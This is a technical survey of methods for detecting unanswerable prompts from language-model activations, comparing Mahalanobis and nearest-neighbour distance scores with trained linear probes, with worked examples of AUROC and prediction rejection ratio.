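# Distance scores and trained probes on language model activations for deciding when to abstain

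## What the detectors read and what they should catch

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it will usually produce something that looks like an answer, whether or not an answer exists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as a response that refrains from answering directly. The model may say that it does not know, or point out what makes the question unanswerable. In the paper's example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. A model can only name a dose here by guessing the weight.

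Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on such questions. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones, and two models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

Another approach adds a detector that reads the model's internal state after the prompt and before the answer, and returns a number. A gate compares that number with a threshold to decide whether the system answers, abstains or asks for clarification. There are two families of detector. A distance score measures how far the internal state lies from the states that familiar prompts produce, and needs no examples of unanswerable prompts. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on prompts labelled answerable or unanswerable. The choice between them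 depends on which catches more on familiar data and which keeps working when the prompts change. Much of the published evidence covers only one family, or measures wrong answers instead of unanswerable prompts, so any comparison must first define what the detectors should catch.

### Activations and where to read them

The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and the vector at one layer and position an activation.

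Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so only the activation at the last token of the prompt can depend on the whole prompt. In a chat model, that token is usually part of the marker that follows the user's text and opens the assistant's turn. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer from the final-layer activation at this position.

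A detector can run before any answer exists because the model has to process the prompt anyway, and that single forward pass produces activations at every layer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, run one pass per prompt, generate nothing, and read the activations at the last prompt token. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, read the same position in layers 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2. The main alternative is to average over all prompt tokens, as Du (2026) does in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*.

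There is decent evidence that a model's activations carry information missing from its answers. A model asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined, may reply 0. Asked what the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` returns, it may reply True, although the expression raises an error. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied such prompts in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction in the activations ranked an impossible prompt above an answerable one about 94% of the time on average, before the model had generated a token. Finding that direction required labelled examples of both classes, and the result covers only violations of formal rules in maths and code. It shows that a simple detector can recover the distinction, but not that the model uses it.

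### Unfamiliar, unanswerable, or about to go wrong

A detector can be built to catch prompts unlike those in its reference set (the activations of prompts taken as familiar), prompts with no proper answer, or prompts that this particular model will answer wrongly. These categories overlap, so they are easy to confuse.

A detector of unfamiliar prompts could easily flag a question the model can answer and miss one that has no answer. "Mia buys some pencils at 20 cents each. How much does she pay?" could come from any school worksheet, but it has no answer because the number of pencils is missing. Few reference sets contain anything like "A walrus owns three kazoos and a bishop confiscates one. How many are left?", yet almost any model will correctly say two.

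Whether a model answers wrongly is a separate matter from whether the question is unusual or unanswerable. "In which year was the inventor John Lofting born?" is an ordinary question with an answer on record, but a small model may still give the wrong year. "What is the capital of France in 2050?" has no answer today, but a model that replies that nobody can know has made no mistake.

The labels also differ in when they change. Familiarity changes with the reference set. Wrong answers change with every new version of the model, so a detector of wrong answers needs fresh labels each time. Unanswerability depends mostly on the prompt, but in some cases it also depends on what the reader is expected to know. For example, Heindrich and colleagues built pairs of prompts that ask the age of a person just mentioned in a short text, and they count the question as answerable for Gerard Butler and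 unanswerable for the unknown "Tania Scott".

Du tested whether unanswerable prompts are also unfamiliar by measuring each prompt's distance from the average activation of answerable prompts of the same form. Across 50 pairs of maths questions, the unanswerable ones were clearly farther from the average (1.06 against 0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B). Across ten pairs of factual questions, the gap was small (0.41 against 0.33) and not statistically significant. Du concludes that a factual question about 2050 looks like any other factual question. That is plausible, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. The unanswerable factual questions were farther away in all three models, and a test this small would miss a moderate effect. The maths gap may reflect how odd the prompts are rather than whether they can be answered, because many of the unanswerable ones mention things like the largest prime or the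 last Fibonacci number.

### Kinds of unanswerability

Prompts can lack a proper answer for different reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues list six scenarios, including questions of personal taste and questions whose answer has changed since the model was trained. Studies of activations mostly focus on five kinds of these prompts.

The usual datasets for questions with missing information are mathematical. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduces SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), for which OpenAI's o3-mini edited competition problems to remove a needed condition, make it vague or make it contradict something else. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) introduces UMWP, which contains unanswerable word problems with human labels.

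SQuAD 2.0 is the standard dataset for questions whose passage lacks the needed fact. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions that stay on the passage's topic and have a tempting wrong answer in it. MuSiQue's questions need facts from several paragraphs. Kamiński and colleagues make a question unanswerable by replacing a needed paragraph with the most similar one that lacks the answer.

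The SelfAware and KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) datasets contain questions about facts that nobody knows. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora, keeping only those that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, had crowdworkers write 3,437 questions for KUQ.

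Du and Hu study structural impossibility, where a formal rule excludes any answer, using maths and code datasets they built themselves. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents FalseQA, a dataset of 2,365 questions with false premises.

| Kind of unanswerability | Example | Datasets | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the question | A problem about subsets of "some positive integers", where the original gave the set {1, 2, …, 2015} | SUM, UMWP | Ask for the missing condition |
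| Missing from the passage | The passage mentions a 1937 whaling treaty; the question asks for its name | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | Say that the passage does not give it |
| Unknown to anyone | Which stock will perform best over the next ten years? | SelfAware, KUQ | Say that nobody knows |
| Structurally impossible | cot(−540°) | Du and Hu's maths and code sets | Say that it is undefined |
| False premise | Name a piece of software that Edison developed | FalseQA | Correct the premise |

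The last column matters to anyone building the gate. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to judge abstention and instructs it to accept a reply that corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question. A gate that prints "I don't know" at every alarm would give a worse reply, and possibly an untrue one, because the model may know that the premise is false. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 and three other large models of that period whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all four went along with the question, but all four said no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs.

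The datasets are more mixed than the table suggests. In a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, Yin and colleagues classed 27% as wholly subjective and 10% as maths problems with too many variables. KUQ includes questions with false assumptions (15%) and ambiguous questions (17%), which Kamiński and colleagues leave out when they use it. Some labels are also wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had answers. In SUM, about 13% of the o3-mini edits that Shi and colleagues reviewed had failed, although people checked the 246 problems in the test set. Papers also differ in how they use "epistemic". Du and Hu apply it to facts missing from a passage, while Kamiński and colleagues reserve it for facts that nobody knows.

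Pooled benchmarks hide these differences. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) counts thirteen partitions of AbstentionBench with missing context and two with answers nobody knows, so an unweighted average over partitions mostly measures performance on missing context.

### What each family needs and returns

Distance scores and trained probes both need access to the model's activations, so they can't be used on models that a company offers only through a text interface. Neither changes the model's weights. A distance score also needs a reference set of activations, and it grows as a new activation moves away from the set's nearest members or its centre. The common choice for measuring distance from the centre is Mahalanobis distance, which also allows for how widely the set spreads in each direction. The score has no natural cut-off. Even if the reference set contains only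 answerable prompts, as in Du's experiments, someone must have established that they are answerable. A linear probe needs prompts labelled as answerable or unanswerable, with examples of both. It returns a weighted sum of the activation's values, often converted to a number between 0 and 1 that is read as the probability that the prompt is unanswerable. The accuracy of that probability depends on how closely the training prompts match the prompts that users send.

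### Grading a score

Suppose a detector gives the scores below to five prompts, and the model then answers all of them. The scores and answers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Prompt | Score | Unanswerable? | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's pencils | 0.9 | yes | 0 |
| The walrus's kazoos | 0.7 | no | 1 |
| Capital of France in 2050 | 0.6 | yes | 0 |
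| Lofting's year of birth | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| Capital of France today | 0.1 | no | 1 |

AUROC is the chance that a random unanswerable prompt scores above a random answerable one. Two unanswerable and three answerable prompts make six pairs. The pencils prompt scores above all three answerable prompts, and the 2050 question scores above two of them but below the walrus prompt. Five of the six pairs are therefore ordered correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the target is wrong answers instead, the same scores order only four of six pairs correctly, and AUROC drops to 0.67.

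The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) starts from answer quality. Reject the highest-scoring prompts one by one and average the quality of the rest: 0.40 with all five, then 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00. The mean of these values, 0.547, is the area under the rejection curve. A perfect ranking would reject the three wrong answers first and reach 0.713. Random rejection stays at 0.40 on average. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the calculation in these steps, and the last one is

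PRR = (score − random) / (perfect − random) = (0.547 − 0.400) / (0.713 − 0.400) = 0.47.

A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. A negative value means rejecting answers by score tends to remove the good ones first, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". PRR also works with graded quality, such as a mark for a translation, whereas AUROC requires yes-or-no labels.

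Some papers compute PRR over only part of the curve, since few systems would be useful if they rejected most of their questions. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) at 75%. On the five prompts, PRR is 0.47 over the whole curve, 0.29 with the 50% cut-off and 0.13 with the 75% cut-off. Using only five prompts exaggerates the differences, but PRR values from papers with different cut-offs still can't be ranked against each other.

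### Matched data, transfer and minimal pairs

Either measure also depends on where the test prompts come from. With matched data, they come from the same dataset as the training prompts. Transfer is performance on a dataset or kind of unanswerability that the score was not fitted on. Kamiński and colleagues test transfer strictly by freezing both the probe and the scaling of its inputs, so that nothing is fitted on the new data. A distance score can be tested the same way by keeping the reference set fixed while the prompts change. The new dataset can be similar to the original, as in transfer from SUM to UMWP, or very different, as in transfer from SelfAware to SUM.

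A detector can score misleadingly well even on matched data. SelfAware and KUQ take their unanswerable questions from websites or crowdworkers, and their answerable ones from existing quiz and reading datasets. Their creators chose the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but Kamiński and colleagues report that a baseline classifier using only weighted word frequencies, and no activations, still reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on each dataset. A probe that does well there may have learned to tell one source of questions from another.

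The usual defence against cues in the wording is to use minimal pairs, each an answerable and an unanswerable prompt that differ only in the detail that removes the answer. FalseQA, for example, pairs a question about software by Edison with one about software by Bill Gates. Kamiński and colleagues find that the word-count baseline falls to 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on their version of MuSiQue, both of which consist of such pairs. The 0.24 is worse than guessing, perhaps because near-identical partners with opposite labels were split between the training and test prompts. Pairs do not remove every cue, however. Du pairs a question about the currency of Japan with one about the currency of Atlantis, and the changed word alone reveals the label.

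## Fitting a distance score without answerability labels

Fitting and using a distance score takes five steps:

1. Choose the reference set, the layer and the token position.
2. Run each reference prompt through the model once and store its activation at that layer and position.
3. Fit the score. For Mahalanobis distance this means computing a mean and a covariance matrix, and for nearest-neighbour distance it means keeping the stored activations.
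4. Run the new prompt through the model and read its activation at the same place.
5. Compute the distance.

The reference prompts need the same system prompt and chat template as live prompts. Otherwise part of the distance comes from the difference in template, and every live prompt looks unfamiliar.

Published work gives limited guidance on where to read the activation, because much of it scores answers that the model has already written. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) computes a distance for every generated token and averages the distances. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations of the generated tokens and computes a single distance. Both scores require a generated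 answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance score for the input alone, using the average of the final-layer vectors of all input tokens. However, its models had a separate encoder for reading the input, which most current chat models lack. In a chat model, the obvious place to read the activation is the last prompt token. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) records the activation there at three depths, but for trained classifiers rather than distance scores.

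The best layer seems to depend on how the score combines tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Averaging the distances of individual tokens ranked answers best in the middle layers on most datasets, while a single distance computed from averaged activations usually did better in the last layer. Both results are about answer quality, so they are weak guidance for detecting unanswerable prompts. Without answerability labels, a builder has to choose the layer in advance or average the distance over several layers.

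### Mahalanobis distance

Write h for the new activation, μ for the mean of the reference activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is then

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the variance, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar prompts vary little.

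Suppose each activation had only two numbers, which varied independently around a reference mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) then has a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point scores higher, even though it is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance, because it is three standard deviations from the mean and the first point is only one and a half.

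Real activations have thousands of numbers that vary together, but rotating the axes makes them uncorrelated, so the same calculation applies. The squared deviation along each new axis is divided by the variance along that axis, and the results are added up. Most papers use this sum as the score. Agnimo and colleagues take its square root, which doesn't change the ranking of prompts.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the internal features of image classifiers. They computed one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix, and scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. Their theoretical motivation was that if each class forms a Gaussian cloud (bell-shaped in every direction) and all the clouds share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have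 the same form as those a standard classifier computes.

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the score to dialogue systems that sort requests into intents, such as asking for the weather. For data without intent labels, they describe a "marginal" version that measures the distance to the mean of all requests. The formula above uses this version.

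Prompts to a general assistant come without such classes, so Lee and colleagues' argument doesn't apply. Podolskiy and colleagues also attribute their good results to fine-tuning, which had placed requests with the same intent close together. A general model has had no such training on the builder's reference prompts. Even after fine-tuning, the detector accepted some requests that closely resembled supported ones, such as "read my friend's text message" when the system could only send messages. An unanswerable prompt that differs from an answerable one in a single detail is likely to cause the same error.

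The length of the activation also makes Σ hard to estimate. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries and has no inverse unless the reference set holds more than 4,096 prompts. The usual fixes are to keep only the directions with the most variance, or to add a small constant to every variance before inverting. Agnimo and colleagues fit their scores on 1,000 examples per task, with models whose activations have 4,096 numbers or more, so their formula needs some such fix. The size of the constant matters because the score divides by the variance. If the constant is too small, directions in which the reference prompts barely vary dominate the score, and if it is too large, the score approaches ordinary distance.

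Activations also differ in length, meaning their distance from zero. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that these differences badly violate the Gaussian assumption in image models. Scaling every feature vector to length one before fitting consistently improved detection across 44 models. This step takes almost no compute, so it is worth trying on language models too, although the image results don't guarantee a gain there.

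### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A sum over thousands of directions can hide unusual values in the few that matter. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers and the reference activations are perfectly Gaussian. Familiar prompts would then score about 4,096 on average, because each direction adds an average of 1, with a standard deviation of about 90. A prompt that lies five standard deviations out in one direction and is ordinary in all the others would score only about 24 higher, which is well within the normal variation.

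Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Unfamiliar photographs from the similar CIFAR-10 collection lay farther out in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions they looked like familiar ones, and those directions made up a large part of the total. The remedy was to subtract a second distance, to a background distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

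RMD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀).

In the 2021 paper, the background was the whole training set without its class labels. Subtracting the background distance reduced the contribution of the uninformative directions to nearly zero and raised AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.75 to 0.81.

This construction needs classes, because without them the reference set and its background would be the same. Text generation has no such classes, so in 2022 Ren and colleagues used a broad outside corpus as the background. For summarisation, they used 10,000 BBC articles as the reference set and 10,000 documents from C4, a large crawl of English web pages, as the background. The score is negative when a text fits the reference set better than the background, and positive when it fits the background better.

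If the background in the two-number example has the same mean as the reference prompts, but variances of 36 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) scores 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 and (0, 1.5) scores 9 − 9 = 0. The subtraction has reversed their order. General text varies as little along the second axis as the reference prompts do, so a deviation there is unusual for any text, and the subtraction cancels it.

Subtracting the background distance could help or hurt on unanswerable prompts. Agnimo and colleagues point out that a text far from both the reference set and the background gets a small score. A question about the last Fibonacci number may be far from both, and the subtraction would then remove the signal that the plain distance detects. A question with a missing quantity is not unusual in that way, and the subtraction might reveal a small deviation that the plain distance hides.

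Ren and colleagues subtract squared distances, while Agnimo and colleagues also take square roots first, and this choice does affect the ranking. Suppose one prompt has squared distances of 9 to the reference set and 4 to the background, and another has 100 and 90. The first prompt scores 5 with squared distances and 1 with roots, while the second scores 10 and about 0.5. The second prompt therefore ranks as more unfamiliar than the first with squared distances, but less unfamiliar with roots.

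Relative distance is closer to a trained probe than it looks. If the reference set and the background have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and leave

RMD(h) = 2(μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant.

This score is a weighted sum of the activation's values, so it has the form of a linear probe that separates reference text from background text. Ren and colleagues describe this link in their 2022 paper and also train such a classifier directly. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the builder knows which corpus each one came from. If the builder filled the background corpus with unanswerable prompts, however, the same formula would be an answerability probe.

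### Nearest neighbours and other alternatives

Mahalanobis distance summarises the reference set with a single mean and covariance. Suppose the reference activations form two tight clusters of equal size, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Their mean is (0, 0), so the midpoint has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible score. A prompt at the centre of either cluster scores about 1. The midpoint is therefore scored as more familiar than either cluster centre, although it is about 3 units from the nearest reference activations.

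Activations may form several clusters when the reference set mixes, say, maths problems with questions about films. *Rainproof* (2022) reports such clusters in the activations of text generators and names the assumption of a single centre as the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance. One remedy is to fit a mean for each cluster and use the smallest distance, as Lee and colleagues did with image classes. This requires topic labels or automatic clustering, but no answerability labels.

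Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made the case for it with image classifiers, after a statistical test had shown that their features were not Gaussian. They scale every activation to length one, z = h/‖h‖, and measure the ordinary distance to the k-th closest member of the reference set:

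r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖.

Here z₍k₎ is the k-th closest reference activation after the same scaling. (The midpoint in the example lies at zero and has no direction to scale, so its distance of 3 is the unscaled one.)

A new prompt looks familiar only if it is close to at least k reference prompts. With k = 1, one stray member of the reference set makes everything near it look familiar. With a large k, a rare but legitimate type of question looks unfamiliar unless the reference set holds at least k examples of it. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose k = 50 for images in 10 classes and k = 200 for images in 100 classes.

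With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance made fewer of these errors on three of the five test sets. Its average was higher because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

The nearest-neighbour score needs no matrix inverse, but the builder has to store every reference activation. Storing 4,096 numbers for each of 10,000 prompts takes about 160 megabytes, which is small compared with the model itself.

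Local outlier factor also uses neighbours, but it compares the density of reference activations around the new prompt with the density around that prompt's nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a value well above 1 means the new prompt is in a sparser region than its neighbours. This is useful when density varies across the reference set, because a distance that is ordinary among varied general questions would be unusually large near a cluster of near-identical maths problems.

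Robust density estimation uses Mahalanobis distance but makes it less sensitive to bad reference prompts. As Agnimo and colleagues describe it, the method first compresses the activations with kernel PCA, which finds a small number of directions that capture most of the variation after a nonlinear transformation. It then estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the reference set, so that a few outliers do not distort them.

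Compression also makes scoring faster. *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) timed several scores on the same batch of text with LLaMA-2-7B. Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class took 7.5 seconds and the relative version 12.7 seconds, compared with 29 milliseconds for robust density estimation and 0.03 milliseconds for a linear probe. The slowest times probably reflect the implementation, because a single Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 17 million multiplications, while LLaMA-2-7B needs roughly 7 billion per token.

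### How labels enter through the reference set

None of these formulas uses answerability labels, but choosing the reference set can require them. Lee and colleagues could use their classifier's training images. For a language model, the equivalent is its pretraining text, which is enormous and usually unpublished. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that a model may perform poorly on parts of that text. The builder therefore has to choose a reference set, and the options differ in how much someone must already know about each prompt.

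| Reference set | What someone must know about each prompt | What a high score means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traffic | Nothing | Unlike what users usually send | An unfiltered log |
| One domain | Where it came from | Outside that domain | The BBC articles of Ren and colleagues |
| Answerable prompts | Whether it has an answer | Unlike answerable prompts | Du's maths and factual questions |
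| Correctly answered prompts | Its right answer and the model's reply | Unlike what this model gets right | The selected answers of Vazhentsev and colleagues |

Raw traffic is the only option in the table that is free of labels by construction, but it includes unanswerable prompts, which can then score as familiar. Suppose unanswerable prompts lie five standard deviations from answerable ones in some direction. With a clean reference set, that direction adds 25 to an unanswerable prompt's Mahalanobis distance. If 2% of the reference prompts are unanswerable, they shift the mean and widen the variance, and the contribution drops to 16. At 20%, it is only about 3. A nearest-neighbour score can fail with even fewer unanswerable prompts. With 10,000 reference prompts and k = 50, fifty similar unanswerable prompts, or 0.5% of the set, are enough to make the next one look familiar.

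Choosing a reference set from one domain requires knowing only the source of each prompt. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) uses text from the domain without class labels. For questions, however, the source often also indicates whether they are answerable. People who compile school maths problems normally keep the ones that have solutions, so a builder who uses their dataset as the reference set benefits from that selection without labelling anything.

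Fitting the score on a set of answerable prompts makes that selection explicit. The fit then uses the answerable half of the labelled data that a probe would be trained on. Such a score is unsupervised only in that fitting uses no unanswerable examples.

Building a reference set from correct answers requires the most knowledge, and the labels apply to only one model. *LPDS* (2026), which varies the wording and numbers of reasoning problems, builds its reference sets from the variations that the model solved. To measure how much this kind of selection contributes, Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted their token-level distances once on all the answers in the training data and once on only those that passed a quality check. Depending on the dataset, the check was either an exact match with the right answer or a minimum score from AlignScore, a model that judges whether one text supports another.

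The selected reference sets gave consistently better results. The largest gains were 0.2 to 0.3 in PRR, on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The distance formula was the same with and without selection, so the improvement came from the labels. In versions that combined the distances with other signals, a minimum AlignScore of 0.3 worked clearly better on MedQUAD than lower minimums, which admitted wrong answers, or higher ones, which excluded good answers.

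These results measure how well a score ranks answer quality, and the same filter could be a poor choice for detecting unanswerable prompts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* finds that answerable questions the model gets wrong lie close to those it gets right, and apart from unanswerable ones. Removing the wrongly answered questions would then discard good examples of answerable prompts and leave a reference set that is smaller, less varied and perhaps biased towards easy questions. If the gate is meant to catch unanswerable prompts, answerability is the better criterion for the filter.

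A builder can also use labels after fixing the reference set. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers, weighting each layer with a logistic regression trained on validation samples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out this weighting, objecting that it requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs and may tie the detector to them. However, Lee and colleagues reported that their settings could also be tuned on familiar data alone. A builder who tries all 32 layers of a model, or ten values of k, and keeps the one with the best AUROC on labelled prompts has used labels in the same way.

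Some nearest-neighbour methods explicitly use labelled examples from both classes. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes kNNGuard, a filter for off-topic prompts. Its reference bank holds equal numbers of allowed and rejected examples. In each of several layers, the nearest examples vote on the new prompt, with closer examples given more weight. Layers that separate the classes better also get more weight. Although kNNGuard measures distances between activations, it counts as a trained classifier when comparing distance scores with trained probes.

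A distance score's advantage of not needing labels is largest when the builder has only raw logs, and it shrinks as the builder checks more of the reference prompts for answerability. If reviewers sort 5,000 logged prompts to find the answerable ones, they also identify the unanswerable ones. A distance score doesn't use the unanswerable prompts, but a probe can be trained on them.

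## Training a linear probe on labelled prompts

The usual procedure for training a probe has six steps, which Kamiński and colleagues follow closely:

1. Collect equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts, about 600 in total from each dataset in their case.
2. Run each prompt through the model once, in the model's own chat template, and store the activation at the last prompt token in every layer.
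3. Set some prompts aside for testing. On the rest, compute the mean and standard deviation of each number in the activation, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
4. At one layer, fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation within the training prompts.
5. Repeat the fit at every layer and keep the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC.
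6. Freeze the weights and the standardisation before scoring any new prompt.

Cross-validation splits the prompts into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. The two prompts in a minimal pair are near-copies with opposite labels, so they should go into the same part.

Training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts prevents a probe from scoring well by always predicting the more common class, but it also distorts the probe's probabilities when live prompts have a different mix. Suppose a probe trained on an even mix gives a prompt a 90% probability of being unanswerable. If only 5% of live prompts are unanswerable, the correct probability is about 32%, even if nothing else has changed.

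Freezing the standardisation matters because a new dataset can shift every activation in the same direction, and recomputing the means on the new prompts would remove that shift.

Accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that a probe works, because with 4,096 numbers per activation and only 600 prompts, some weighted sum will separate almost any assignment of labels, including a random one. When Kamiński and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained again, AUROC on held-out prompts fell to 0.47–0.52, while probes trained on the correct labels averaged at least 0.94 in every model.

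Cross-validation is less reliable for choosing the layer. When the same researchers added two datasets to their original four, the best common layer moved from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 26 to 31 in Granite 4.1 8B. This suggests that many layers perform about equally well on matched data and that small differences determine which one scores highest.

### Logistic regression and difference in means

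Write x for the standardised activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into the probability that the prompt is unanswerable:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Fitting chooses the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of training prompts and y is 1 for an unanswerable prompt and 0 for an answerable one. An unanswerable prompt contributes 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. The last term is the penalty on large weights, and λ sets its size.

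The difference-in-means direction needs no such search. It is

v = μᵤ − μₐ,

the mean activation of the unanswerable prompts minus that of the answerable ones. A new prompt's score is the length of its activation along this direction, v·h/‖v‖. Of all possible directions, v puts the two class means farthest apart. It ignores how widely the prompts in each class spread around their mean, whereas logistic regression takes the spread into account.

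Take again an activation of two independent numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose unanswerable prompts average 2 higher than answerable ones on the first number and 1 higher on the second. The second gap is smaller, but it amounts to two standard deviations and the first gap to only one. The difference-in-means direction is (2, 1), so it gives more weight to the less reliable number. If both classes are Gaussian, its AUROC is 0.81. Logistic regression, with plenty of data and a small penalty, gives the second number eight times the weight of the first and reaches 0.94. (Standardising before taking the means would nearly close the gap here, because the two numbers vary independently. The numbers in real activations vary together, and standardising them one at a time doesn't remove that.)

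As the penalty strength λ grows, the logistic weights shrink and their direction approaches the difference in means of the standardised activations. A smaller λ allows the probe to depart further from that direction to fit the details of its training prompts.

### The first answerability probes

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, introduced this kind of probe for answerability. They used three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). Each prompt paired a question with a passage. The three datasets came from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google queries. To make an NQ question unanswerable, they replaced the paragraph containing the answer with the most similar other paragraph from the same article.

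For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable prompts. It read the last layer at the first generated token, a slightly later position than the last prompt token in current work. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unanswerable) with recall (the share of unanswerable prompts that the detector flags):

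F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a standard prompt that never mentions abstaining, F1 was above 75% for every model and dataset. The table gives the range over the three models. The last column shows the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt, calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

| Dataset | Model's own abstentions, standard prompt | Model's own abstentions, prompt that allows abstaining | Probe, standard prompt | Flagging everything |
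|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46% | 85–92% | 83–90% | 67% |
| NQ | 6–22% | 84–86% | 86–87% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 7–17% | 54–75% | 76–78% | 57% |

The probes far outperformed the models' own abstentions under the standard prompt. Much of that advantage disappeared once the prompt told the model what to reply when a question had no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, this instruction alone did slightly better than the probe, and the probe had a clear lead only on MuSiQue. On NQ, 69% of the test prompts were unanswerable, so flagging every prompt as unanswerable would have scored almost as well as the probe.

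Slobodkin and colleagues also tested each probe on the other two datasets. F1 fell, but stayed well above that of a probe trained on the model's input embeddings, which do not yet depend on the rest of the prompt. They took this as a sign that the probes had learned something that was not specific to one dataset. However, the embedding probe is a weak baseline. Even when trained and tested on the same dataset, its F1 was only 15% to 48%, lower than that of flagging every prompt.

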